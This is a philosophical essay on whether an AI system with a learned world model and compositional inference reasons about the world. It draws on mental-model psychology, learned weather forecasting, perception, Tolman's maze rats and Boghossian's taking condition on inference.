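# Whether a Learned World Model and Compositional Inference Count as Reasoning About the World

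## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Some artificial systems learn from examples to represent their subject matter internally, such as the state of a board game or the layout of a region. Some also give correct answers they were not taught, apparently by combining facts they learned separately. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system reasons about the world or only produces the answers that reasoning would produce. The disagreement is sharpest over language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, observe that the same system strikes one researcher as intelligent and another as a pattern-matching device. They attribute part of the disagreement to words like "reasoning", which different disciplines use differently.

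The claim at issue is that a system reasons about a domain if it has an accurate learned representation of that domain and combines parts of the representation to reach new conclusions. The claim has three readings, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others. The possession reading, the boldest, holds that having an accurate representation is already reasoning. The use reading holds that reasoning consists of the representation together with the procedures that operate on it, so an accurate representation that no procedure uses does not count. The more cautious evidence reading treats the representation and procedures as signs that a system probably reasons, but holds that reasoning itself is something further, which the system might lack.

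The same experiment can bear differently on each reading. Suppose a researcher finds an accurate map inside a network and then shows that the network's answers never depend on it. This doesn't affect the possession reading, but on the use reading the map no longer supports the claim that the network reasons. A defender of the evidence reading can accept every experimental result in the field and still decline to call what the system does "reasoning" until someone says what the further ingredient is and shows that the system has it.

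### From working models to deductions

The use reading is the oldest in psychology. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that thought models external events in three steps. A thinker translates an external process into words, numbers or other symbols, then arrives at other symbols "by a process of reasoning, deduction, inference". Finally, the thinker translates the new symbols back into external events, as in building a bridge to a design, or at least recognises that a prediction has come true.

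Craik used "model" to mean a physical system with "a similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, one that works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time. It need not look like that process. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, which uses pulleys on levers to combine oscillations of various frequencies into one whose height closely follows the tide at a given place. Predicting a tide with the machine involves all three steps: settings stand in for the external process, the mechanism moves to new settings, and someone reads these as a tide. Craik concluded that prediction of this kind is not unique to minds. He also gave a mechanical account of contradiction, in which neural patterns that stand for A = B, B = C and A ≠ C cannot all stay active together, and the inconsistency is the clash between them.

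Craik presented this as a hypothesis, and added that any working model is an analogy that must break down somewhere. How far it amounts to a theory of reasoning is open to dispute. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, say that Craik used models for anticipating events and left reasoning to verbal rules, citing a later passage of his book. The chapter that sets out the three steps does not quite support that reading, since it puts inference in the middle step and compares that step to the movement of gears. But the chapter does not demonstrate that a model can take someone from premises to a conclusion that follows from them.

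The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird supplied one. Around 1980, as Johnson-Laird (2010) recalls in *Mental models and human reasoning*, psychologists believed that people reason with formal rules like those of a logical calculus. Johnson-Laird (1988), in *Reasoning by rule or model?*, set that view against his own with problems about objects on a table. The jug is on the right of the cup, the plate is on the left of the cup, the knife is in front of the plate, and the fork is in front of the jug. How does the knife lie in relation to the fork? Someone who understands the four sentences can build one layout from them:

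```
plate    cup    jug
knife           fork
```

The knife is on the left of the fork, but no premise relates the knife to the fork or the plate to the jug. On a rule theory, the reasoner needs a rule of transitivity (if x is left of y and y is left of z, then x is left of z) to connect the plate and jug, and then another rule to carry that relation over to the knife and fork in front of them. On Johnson-Laird's account, transitivity emerges from the meanings of the relations once the reasoner has built the layout, so nobody has to store it as a rule.

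A valid conclusion has to hold in every layout that fits the premises, so reading an answer off one layout is not deduction. The reasoner must also look for a layout that refutes the answer. If the second premise says instead that the plate is on the left of the jug, two layouts fit, because the cup may stand on either side of the plate. The knife is left of the fork in both. If, in addition, the fork is in front of the cup, the two layouts disagree, and the premises don't settle whether the knife is left or right of the fork.

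These variants let Johnson-Laird and his colleague Ruth Byrne test the theories against each other. If people build models, the problem with one layout should be the easiest. The rule theory predicts that the problem with two layouts and a valid conclusion should be easier than the one-layout problem, because its changed premise states the relation between plate and jug, which people must derive in the original. Eighteen adults each tried four problems of each kind. They correctly answered 70% of the one-layout problems, 46% of those with two layouts and a valid conclusion, and 8% of those with no valid conclusion.

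That experiment was small, but it was not the only one, and defenders of rules had replies. *Deductive Reasoning*, a review by Johnson-Laird (1999), reports that Lance Rips blamed the result of a closely related experiment on instructions that may have encouraged mental images and on an irrelevant premise that may have distracted people. Later work on problems about order in time found the same difference with no irrelevant premise in either sort of problem. Martin Braine, another rule theorist, conceded that "much reasoning does use mental models". So there is fair evidence that people solve spatial problems by building and inspecting models. This doesn't show that anything that builds and inspects a model is reasoning, and Johnson-Laird's own definition leaves room for doubt. The review defines reasoning as "a process of thought that yields a conclusion from percepts, thoughts, or assertions",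 and adds that it may be almost unconscious but must be systematic. We can test whether a machine's process is systematic, but whether it is a process "of thought" is close to the question in dispute.

### World models, composition and the word "inference"

"World model" is now a common phrase in artificial intelligence, with several meanings. *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) defines it fairly exactly, as a representation of real-world processes that preserves their structure and captures, in abstract form, how they work causally. Preserving structure here means that the representation is a homomorphic mapping, in which the relations among the symbols match the relations among the things. For towns on a line, such a mapping gives each town x a number f(x) such that f(x) < f(y) whenever x lies west of y. The essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* also requires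 that a world model be compressed and that a system can run it as a simulation.

The causal condition hardly applies in a domain where nothing happens, such as a fixed row of towns. The requirement to preserve structure still applies, as does Yildirim and Paul's condition for knowledge of the world, that the subject must use the model to grasp the fact in question. Together, these define a world model as an internal representation that preserves the structure of a domain and that the system's behaviour depends on. It need not be complete or accurate everywhere.

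Yildirim and Paul show why the dependence matters with two questions they put to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They asked ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and each time the model correctly answered that the ball on the box was easier. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, eight of the ten answers were that the cube on the sphere was easier. A system that used a model of how round and flat objects bear weight should treat the two questions alike, while one that compared how familiar the phrases sound might not. Ten repetitions of two prompts on an old system are only an illustration, but they help clarify the paper's distinction between "instrumental" knowledge, which is the ability to do tasks, and "worldly" knowledge, which requires a world model. They leave open how much worldly knowledge language models have, and regard Othello-GPT,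 a small network trained on sequences of moves in a board game, as a sign that predicting text-like sequences can produce some.

Compositional inference is combining separately stored pieces of information, according to their structure, to reach a conclusion that the system had not stored. A system that repeats a memorised sentence such as "town A is west of town C" is not doing this. Nor is a system that answers "A" because A often occurs near the word "west", even when the answer is right. Structure matters because "A is west of B" and "B is west of A" contain the same words and differ only in the positions of the towns in the sentence.

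In a language model, a world model would have to be in the numbers the network computes as it processes text. As Millière and Buckner explain, the program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, so that the vector for "it" in a sentence about a student and an easy class can carry information about the class. The numbers at each stage are the network's activations. They depend on the text and on the network's weights, which are fixed by training. The network uses the final activations to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first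 train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and then train it further on examples of good answers and on human rankings of its responses.

This description does not establish whether such a system can reason. It leaves open whether the activations contain a world model, which only work on trained networks can settle. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from such a description that the system only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. The conclusion does not follow, because the later training has other aims and the objective that shaped a network is not a full account of what the network came to do.

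The word "inference" can cause confusion because it appears in the same papers with three different senses. In philosophy and ordinary speech, to infer is to draw a conclusion from premises or information. In statistics, inference is estimating something unknown from data, as when a pollster estimates a country's opinion from a sample. Yildirim and Paul use the word in a sense close to this when they write that a language model "infers" from a prompt what task it faces. Engineers call it inference whenever a trained network runs on an input and gives an output, even if the network only sorts photographs of cats. Showing that a machine performs inference in the engineering sense therefore does not show that it draws conclusions. Without a qualifier, "inference" here always means drawing a conclusion.

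### Ten towns in a row

A small invented example shows how the terms work together. Ten towns, A to J, lie in a line from west to east. Three simple systems each receive the nine facts about neighbours: A is west of B, B is west of C, and so on up to I and J. Each system must then identify the town further west in each of the 45 possible pairs. Nine of these pairs are the neighbours already given, and 36 are new.

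One system is a table of the nine facts. It answers the nine taught questions correctly but can only guess at the other 36, so it gets 18 of those right on average.

Another scorer works out the share of each town's appearances in which it was the western member of the pair, and picks the town with the larger share. A appears once, as the western town, and scores 1, while J appears once, as the eastern town, and scores 0. Every other town appears twice, once on each side, and scores one half. Among the untaught pairs, this scorer is right on the eight that include A and on seven more that include J, which makes 15. The other 21 are ties. If it guesses at random on those, it can expect 25.5 correct answers out of 36, or about 71%. The scorer has no information about the order of the eight towns in the middle, and it even ties on seven of the nine facts it was taught, but someone who saw only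 the 71% might credit it with a rough grasp of the geography.

The remaining system stores positions, with A at 1, B at 2 and so on, and answers by comparing two numbers. It gets all 36 right. Programs like this have existed for a long time. *The Predictive Power of Spatial Relational Reasoning Models* describes SpatialReasoner, an implementation of Johnson-Laird's theory. Given that A is left of B and C is right of B, SpatialReasoner assigns the three objects the coordinates 0, 1 and 2 along a line, then checks them for relations that no premise stated, such as that A is left of C.

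Suppose E moves to the western end of the line. In the position system, one number changes, from 5 to 0. That corrects E's comparisons with A, B, C and D and leaves the other 41 as they were. The scorer handles the move badly. Adding the fact that E is west of A to its tally raises E's share to two thirds, which puts E ahead of every other town, but it also lowers A's share from 1 to one half, which turns seven comparisons that A used to win into ties. A fourth system is a table containing all 45 answers. It gave the same answers as the position system before the move, but now needs four separate corrections.

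On the possession reading, the position system reasons even before anyone asks it a question. This is hard to accept, because it implies that ten numbers in a file are reasoning while the computer is switched off. The system also reasons on the use reading, which has better grounds for this conclusion, but its defenders must explain where the inference takes place. The system combines the facts when it works out the positions. To answer a question, it then only has to compare two numbers, which a critic could call looking something up. If a programmer had typed in the ten positions by hand, the system would give the same 45 answers and respond to E's move in the same way, without ever having combined two facts. Perfect scores on untaught questions therefore do not establish compositional inference unless one also knows how the positions got there. A defender of the evidence reading will want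 something different again, and may say that comparing numbers is not reasoning, however the numbers arose.

Real systems are larger and far harder to inspect, but the same points determine whether what they do counts as reasoning about the world. It is best to consider these points in this order, because the later findings mean little until the earlier questions are answered.

1. What must a step from information to conclusion be like to count as inference? The philosopher Paul Boghossian requires the reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw it because of that; rival standards look only at the kind of computation involved.
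2. What other process, such as lookup or association, would have given the same answers, and on which questions would its answers differ?
3. Does the system contain a representation with the structure of the domain, and do its answers change as they should when someone alters that representation?
4. How accurate is the representation, and over what part of the domain?
5. Did the system reach its new conclusions by combining facts it held separately, or did the conclusions, or something equivalent to them, come ready-made?
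6. Does it work through intermediate steps, and does the answer depend on them?

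## Cases that any standard of reasoning has to sort

The example of the ten towns is too simple to settle what reasoning requires, because few people have a firm view on whether comparing two numbers counts as reasoning. Most people have firmer views about weather models, eyesight and animals in mazes. A standard of reasoning may contradict those views, but its proponents then need to explain why.

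### A weather model and its users

For decades, computers have forecast the weather by solving equations for the movement and heat of the air. Newer models learn from records of past weather. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price et al., 2025) describes one of them, Google DeepMind's FGN. FGN takes two descriptions of the global atmosphere, six hours apart. Each has 84 numbers, for quantities such as temperature and wind at various heights, at every point of a quarter-degree grid. FGN computes the state of the atmosphere six hours later, which becomes part of the input for the next step. Sixty steps make a 15-day forecast. Random variation inside the network makes each run different, so a set of runs (56 in the paper's tests) gives the range of weather to expect.

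FGN is a good candidate for a world model. During training, the developers scored its forecasts one place and one quantity at a time, and never checked whether the forecasts for different places fitted together. The forecasts still have realistic patterns across whole regions, which Alet and colleagues attribute to the network's design.

Models of this kind are also accurate. WeatherNext Cyclones, a later model from the same company, gave at least a day more lead time on average than the leading operational models for tropical cyclones from 2023 to 2025, according to the abstract quoted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*. Its three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, Jacobs (2025) reports climate scientist Brian McNoldy's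 preliminary comparison of Google DeepMind's forecasts with those of the main American physics-based model for 13 storms in the 2025 Atlantic season. Five days ahead, the learned model's average error in storm position was 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the physics-based model.

Few people would say that an AI weather model reasons about a hurricane, but many would say it of the specialist at the US National Hurricane Center who studies the forecast and concludes that a town needs a warning. Accuracy cannot explain the difference, because Google DeepMind's track forecasts for the year were better than the Center's own by September 2026, as Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. The philosopher Ned Block made the more general point that good answers don't establish intelligence by imagining a machine that looks up a stored reply to whatever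 anyone says to it.

A more promising explanation is that the model supplies a picture and its users draw the inferences, as with Craik's tide predictor. Dan Brown, who heads operations at the Center, describes this division of labour in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next, so specialists decide which models suit a given storm and blend them. Brown adds that an algorithm does not use live data from aircraft and satellites to work out the storm's present structure.

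That last point is becoming less true. FGN does depend on others for its starting point, which comes from data assimilation. *From observations to forecasts* (2026), by the European forecasting centre ECMWF, explains that in this procedure a weather service combines readings from satellites, ground stations and aircraft with a short-range forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF now also runs a learned system that forecasts directly from the readings. *Huracan* (2025) presents another system that uses only observations, and reports that it matched or beat ECMWF's main ensemble forecast on 80.2% of the combinations of quantity and lead time. If FGN fails to reason only because someone else prepares its input, these systems should count as reasoners, but it's hard to believe that a forecaster starts to reason when it receives raw readings.

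How the forecast is used afterwards seems more important. A model can support people's inferences through its output, but it makes inferences itself only if it uses its conclusions as premises for other conclusions or as guides to action. FGN does better on this test than intuition suggests, because it uses its result for 6 a.m. as a premise, so to speak, for its result for noon. But that is its only use of the result, and it draws no conclusions about harbours or evacuation routes. A ship's report at 6 a.m. also doesn't change a forecast already under way, because the correction has to wait for the next run. On the use reading, FGN can therefore count as making some inferences about how the atmosphere develops, but only the people who read the forecast draw conclusions about what the storm means.

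### Vision and unconscious inference

When a weather service blends a forecast with new readings, it gives more weight to whichever it has reason to think is more reliable. Human perception appears to do something similar. In the 1860s the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that seeing depends on "unconscious inference". The light reaching the eye could come from many arrangements of objects, and Helmholtz held that we see the one that would normally produce it. He thought these conclusions resemble ordinary ones drawn from past experience, except that we are unaware of drawing them and cannot withdraw them at will.

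Psychologists later gave the idea a mathematical form. Suppose someone looks at a block while holding it. Sight gives a height of 10 cm with a variance of 1, and touch gives 12 cm with a variance of 4. (Variance is the average squared error over many repetitions.) If the errors of the two senses are independent and neither sense is biased, the most reliable way to average them is to weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

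```
weight on sight  = (1/1) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8
weight on touch  = (1/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.2
combined height  = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4 cm
variance         = 1 / (1/1 + 1/4)     = 0.8
```

The combined estimate is more reliable than sight alone. A plain average would give 11 cm with a variance of 1.25, which is worse than ignoring touch.

Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, tested whether people combine the senses in this way. Their subjects judged the height of a simulated ridge that they could see, feel, or both. The experimenters first measured how finely subjects could tell heights apart by touch alone, and by sight alone at four levels of visual noise. They used these measurements to estimate the variances, and so the weights that the formula predicts. They then presented ridges whose seen and felt heights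 differed slightly. Subjects' judgements stayed close to the seen height when the image was clear and moved towards the felt height as the noise increased, roughly as predicted. Subjects also told heights apart more finely with both senses than with either alone, about as well as the formula predicts.

This is good evidence that perception performs inference in the statistical sense. It is weaker evidence of inference in the ordinary sense, because agreement with the formula shows only what the process computes. If one spring pulls a pointer towards the 10 cm mark and another, a quarter as stiff, pulls it towards the 12 cm mark, the pointer comes to rest at 10.4 cm, but nobody would say that the springs had inferred a height. The perceptual process is more flexible than the springs, because its weights shifted with the noise in the experiment, whereas someone has to replace a spring when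 one of the senses becomes less reliable. However, a more elaborate mechanism could adjust its own springs.

Perceptual estimates respond much less to what the perceiver knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are the same length, but one ends in arrowheads and the other in forked tails, and the line with the tails looks longer. It still looks longer after someone measures the lines and comes to believe they are equal. Psychologists disagree about which features of the drawing cause the illusion, but the usual explanation for its persistence is that beliefs about ruler readings don't feed into the process that estimates length. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this informational encapsulation.

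The philosopher Stephen Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls states "subdoxastic" if they help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. In one example, from Bela Julesz's experiments on depth, each eye saw the same random pattern of dots, except that Julesz had shifted a section of one copy sideways. People saw that section float in front of the rest or sink behind it, and could not say why. Some state in them must have registered the shift, but Stich argues that it was not a belief, because people have no conscious access to it and it is largely cut off from the inferences that connect their beliefs.

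Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Someone could come to believe that a dot is out of place by trusting a friend or reading an instrument, and could then use that belief in an argument about anything. The subdoxastic state with the same content has hardly any causes except the images on the retinas, and it leads only to judgements about depth and perhaps a few other visual matters. In Stich's example from language, your capacity for speech stores a grammatical rule, and you also believe that if this rule holds, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You have both premises in some form, but you will not infer from them that Chomsky is mistaken.

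Stich thinks vision may involve inference despite this isolation. Gilbert Harman had argued that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina. Since Harman also held that inference is a relation among beliefs, he found some reason to say that we believe the stimulations. Stich accepts that inference probably reaches that far but rejects the principle that only beliefs take part in it. He treats whether a perceptual process is enough like ordinary inference to deserve the name as an empirical question, and he thought in 1978 that the answer might well be yes. Susanna Siegel goes further in *Inference and Experience*, where she argues that a perceptual experience can itself be the conclusion of an inference. So a state's isolation is a reason to deny that it is one of the person's beliefs, but it takes a further argument to show that the process behind it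 isn't inference.

Isolation is also a matter of degree. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the beliefs people put into words are less well integrated than philosophers suppose, and that other states are better integrated, so neither kind fully meets the test.

Gareth Evans proposed a related condition, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone can think that a is F, and has the ideas of b and of being G, they must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. For example, someone who can think that Ann is happy and that Ben is tall must also be able to think that Ann is tall and that Ben is happy. Stich's test concerns which further states a state can lead to, while Evans's constraint concerns which other thoughts the thinker must be able to have. Evans applied the constraint to conceptual thought and allowed that perception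 can carry information without meeting it, so a visual state that fails the constraint may still represent something.

A system can meet Evans's constraint with very few concepts. The position system from the ten towns example can represent any town as lying west of any other, so it is fully general over its ten names and one relation, but it cannot represent a town as large or flooded. The constraint is demanding for a person because a person has so many ideas to combine. For an artificial system, we also need to know how many kinds of information its representations can combine with.

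### Rats in mazes

Evans used a rat to make a similar point in an earlier paper, *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). A rat that has become ill from a food avoids it afterwards. A man who believes that the food is poisonous may avoid it too, but he can also warn a friend or poison an enemy. His belief can serve any purpose he has, while the rat's state only makes it avoid the food. Whether real rats are so limited is an empirical question, and psychologists had been arguing about it since the 1920s.

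In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the best-known experiment on learning without reward. Three groups of hungry rats ran a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day and made steadily fewer errors. Another never found food and continued to make many errors. The third found no food until the end of its run on day 11. On day 12, after that single rewarded run, these rats did as well as those that had received food from the start, according to the summary of the data in Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Tolman concluded that they had learned the layout while wandering without reward, which he called latent learning, and had no reason to use what they had learned until there was food to reach.

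The result was hard to reconcile with Edward Thorndike's law of effect, according to which an animal learns a response because a reward follows it. Ormrod (2008) notes that it suggested reward may matter less to learning than behaviourists had supposed. One of several replies from defenders of association was that the third group did receive a small reward each day, because the experimenters took the rats out of the maze when they reached the end. This reward could have slowly built up the right habits, and food would then only have made the rats keener to act on them. Clark Hull, the leading theorist of habit, included such an incentive effect in his later system.

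Another reply does not depend on reward during the first ten days. As a rat explores, it may associate each stretch of the maze with the next. When it finds food at the end, the value of the food can spread back along this chain, so that each turning becomes attractive because of the one that follows. This explanation requires no map of the whole maze, but it is not clear that it excludes inference. A rat that learns that an alley leads to a box, and later that the box contains food, heads for the alley, combining two facts it learned on separate occasions. Calling the mechanism associative does not settle whether it counts as inference, and the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that some animals' choices do.

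The latent learning effect has held up well. Hugh Blodgett had already reported it in 1929 in rats that first found food on the third or seventh day, so Tolman and Honzik's experiment was partly a replication. Donald Thistlethwaite reviewed the many studies that followed and concluded in 1951 that the effect was real.

The evidence that rats can work out new routes is less secure. In one of Tolman and Honzik's detour experiments, three paths of increasing length led to food, and the two shorter ones shared their final stretch. The rats had learned to prefer the shortest path, then the middle one. When the experimenters blocked the shared stretch, a rat that fell back on its next strongest habit should have tried the middle path. Most of the rats instead went straight to the longest path, as if they had concluded that a block on the shortest path also closed the middle one.

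The more famous test is the sunburst maze of 1946, by Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish. Rats learned a single roundabout route from a circular table to food. The experimenters then blocked it and opened 18 new paths that fanned out from the table. Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) explains that rats that had only learned which responses brought food should choose path 9 or 10, the ones most like the old route, while rats with a map should choose path 6, which pointed towards the food. About 36% of the rats chose path 6, more than chose any other path and far above the 6% or so expected from random choice. Most of the rats went elsewhere, though, so the programme overstates the result when it says they did exactly what a map would predict. There was also a lamp near the food during training and testing, so some of the rats may have just headed for the light.

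Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the result. Gentry, Brown and Kaplan ran a similar test in 1947 and did not find the same preference. Grieves and Dudchenko (2013) found that rats failed to take a novel shortcut but could take one they had previously experienced. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* criticises psychology textbooks for leaving out the follow-up studies, and cites two researchers who in 1996 rejected the idea of cognitive maps or said there was no reason to credit mammals with them. One of the two, Andrew Bennett, pointed out that an animal can take a new shortcut without a map if it recognises a familiar landmark from a new angle or keeps track of its own movements.

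Even Tolman's own view is in dispute. His 1948 article *Cognitive maps in rats and men* is regarded as an early work of cognitive psychology, but Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that this reading imposes later ideas on it.

The maze experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the one usually drawn from them. Rats can store information that does not yet affect their behaviour, and use it soon after they gain a reason to. This matters for the choice between the possession and use readings, because the third group already had on day 10 whatever knowledge of the maze they would show on day 12, and a performance test on day 10 would have missed it. But Tolman's grounds for crediting them with that knowledge came from the change in their performance after the food appeared.

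### Tracking states and understanding

A rat that finds another route to its food may be reasoning about the maze without understanding why anyone built it. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) use cases from the philosophy of science to distinguish these two abilities. They define a world model as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which the states change, and they argue that having one does not amount to understanding. They do not claim that AI systems cannot understand, and they leave "understanding" undefined because philosophers haven't agreed on a definition.

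The first case comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. It involves a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. Someone sets 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. The cascade tests 641 for divisors other than 1 and itself, and a particular line of dominoes would fall if it found one, but the line stays up. A system that tracks every domino can explain this by pointing out that no neighbouring domino fell, and can trace the causes all the way back. It can predict everything that happens and still miss the reason the line stays up, which is that 641 is prime.

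The other cases concern proofs and theories. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that one can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. For example, many mathematicians can easily verify Don Zagier's one-sentence proof about primes such as 13, which is the sum of the squares 4 and 9, but still struggle to understand it. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom allows electrons only certain orbits. Karl Popper held that someone who can picture the orbits still doesn't understand the theory unless they know the problem Bohr meant it to solve. That problem was why atoms give off light only at sharply separated frequencies.

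The best reply, which Gupta and Pruthi consider themselves, is that a world model could include "641 is prime" among its states, as well as dominoes and electrons. They answer that a defender who may add any abstraction can explain away any failure. The theory could then never be wrong, and would amount to the claim that world models capture understanding if we put the understanding into them.

This answer works against someone who adds the state after the fact, but it is less convincing if experiments can show that a system already has that state. A system that tracks only dominoes has to run the cascade again for each new number. One that also represents whether a number is prime could predict immediately that the line will stay up for 643 and go down for 649, which is 11 times 59. It could make the same predictions about a machine built from water pipes. If an experimenter changed the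 internal state that supposedly stands for "prime" and the predictions did not change, the claim that it stands for "prime" would be false. Experiments can therefore refute the claim that a system has an enriched world model, as long as its defenders say beforehand which states they expect to find.

The proofs and Bohr's atom are harder to handle in this way, because what is missing is a grasp of why someone took a step or proposed a theory, but they also do less damage to the claim about reasoning. A student who works through Zagier's proof line by line without seeing the point of it has still reasoned, and mathematics may even be reasoning without a world model. Gupta and Pruthi give good reasons not to infer "it understands" from "it has a world model", but their cases don't settle whether a system that uses its world model to reach new conclusions is reasoning.

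### Use, openness and revision

These cases yield three conditions for reasoning. The system itself must use the representation, whatever its users do with the output. Information from other sources must be able to affect its conclusions. The system must also be able to correct a conclusion that new evidence contradicts. The cases meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Case | Use by the system itself | Openness to other information | Revision |
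|---|---|---|---|
| FGN | To compute the next six hours | Only through the two atmospheric states it starts from | None during a run |
| Visual estimate of length | Guides action and belief | Other sensory cues, but not a ruler reading | Follows the cues, but not what the person knows |
| A person's belief about the two lines | In any plan or argument | Almost anything the person learns | After one measurement |
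| Tolman's rats | To choose a path | At least the discovery of food | After one rewarded run |
| Position system for the ten towns | To answer questions about order | Only facts about order | One changed number corrects every comparison |

Of use, openness and revision, use is the hardest to give up, since only the possession reading can do without it. The other two are better treated as matters of degree. A standard that required complete openness would exclude vision, which Stich was willing to count as inference, and perhaps people as well, since nobody uses everything they know to answer every question. Requiring no openness would admit the position system and perhaps the springs. How much openness it is sensible to require depends on the claim. A system can be said to reason about the order of ten towns if facts about their order can change its answers. If the claim is that it reasons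 about the world, we should expect many kinds of information to be able to change them.

A system could meet all three conditions without any awareness of why its premises support its conclusions. Stich's subdoxastic processes lack that awareness, and Tolman's rats probably do too. Anyone who accepts Boghossian's taking condition will therefore say that the conditions leave out what makes a transition an inference.

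## Whether a reasoner must take its premises as support

Someone wakes up and remembers that it rained in the night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, uses a similar example to identify his subject, "reasoning with beliefs". The person does this reasoning, rather than some mechanism inside her, even when it is quick and takes little effort. Boghossian asks what makes it more than one thought following another.

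Inference requires more than one thought causing another. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) describes a depressive who, on thinking "I am having so much fun", always goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second because of what it is about. But the man does not treat his fun as evidence of suffering, so he hasn't drawn a conclusion, and it would be odd to accuse him of drawing a hasty one.

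Boghossian's explanation is that the depressive fails the taking condition. As quoted in *Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way, 2016), the condition says that every inference involves "the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion" and drawing the conclusion "because of that fact". If the depressive came to believe that his fun was evidence of suffering, but still had the gloomy thought out of habit, he would meet only the first part of the condition.

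Boghossian also has a more general motive: he wants to describe a kind of thinking that people can answer for. When someone infers, the premises become their basis for believing the conclusion. That basis can be good or bad, and we can hold the person responsible for it. Digestion can also go well or badly, but people aren't responsible for it in this way because they don't directly control it. Boghossian concludes that inference must be an action that a person performs with the aim of working out what they have reason to believe.

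The philosopher Hilary Kornblith says that the piping plover reasons. The bird pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops doing so for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. Kornblith counts this as reasoning because the bird's representations interact on the basis of their content. Boghossian replies that the depressive's thoughts also interact in this way. He doesn't count the plover, the visual system or machines as reasoning, and says that we hold, at best, a machine's designers, builders or users responsible for its "inferences". He allows that Kornblith's looser notion may describe what animals and machines do, but claims that it isn't the notion that matters when we assess someone's rationality.

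### Carroll's regress

The simplest reading of the taking condition is that a reasoner believes that the premises support the conclusion. Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why this reading is in trouble. It begins with a short argument in the style of Euclid:

```
A   Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
B   The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
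Z   The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.
```

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to make him accept it. Achilles asks him to grant a further statement, C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, then asks why he should accept Z given these three premises. Achilles now needs D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that as well and still does not accept Z. Each statement that Achilles adds to justify the inference becomes another premise, and the Tortoise still has to infer Z from the premises.

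A belief that one's premises support one's conclusion looks very much like C. The woman in the rain example would believe that it rained, that if it rained the streets are wet, and that these two facts support the conclusion that the streets are wet. To use the third belief, she would apparently have to reason that the premises support the conclusion, that the premises are true, and that the conclusion is therefore true. This new inference would need its own taking belief, and so on without end. Boghossian calls this the egress regress.

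The ingress regress concerns how the reasoner acquired the taking belief. McHugh and Way give the example of someone who believes that fingerprints on a weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it. A person would ordinarily infer that belief from what they know about fingerprints in general, but this earlier inference would need a taking belief of its own.

### Following a rule

Boghossian originally answered that taking consists in following a rule, as Hlobil explains in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*. The woman applies modus ponens, the rule that allows one to conclude q from p and "if p, then q". A rule is not a premise, so it doesn't join the Tortoise's list. But applying a rule also seems to require reasoning, because one must infer what to do from the rule and the fact that it covers the present case. Boghossian found no satisfactory analysis of rule-following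 that avoided this problem. He concluded that we must either do without the ordinary idea of a person reasoning or accept rule-following as "an unanalyzable primitive".

By 2018 he was more hopeful, and held that people can enter a taking state through intuition, a vivid impression that whenever premises of this kind are true, the conclusion must be too. An impression doesn't need a supporting argument, so the ingress regress never starts. He responds to the egress regress with the example of a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. The intention guides each stroke without any inference. When people infer too quickly to notice any taking, he says, the taking guides them tacitly, as the rules for unlocking a phone guide a practised user.

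Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, doubts that the tennis example shows guidance without inference. The player hits a backhand because he believes the ball is coming to his left. Moving from that belief and his general intention to a particular stroke has the form of an inference, even if he has no time to think it through. Smithies claims only that nobody has given a convincing example of guidance without inference, not that it is incoherent.

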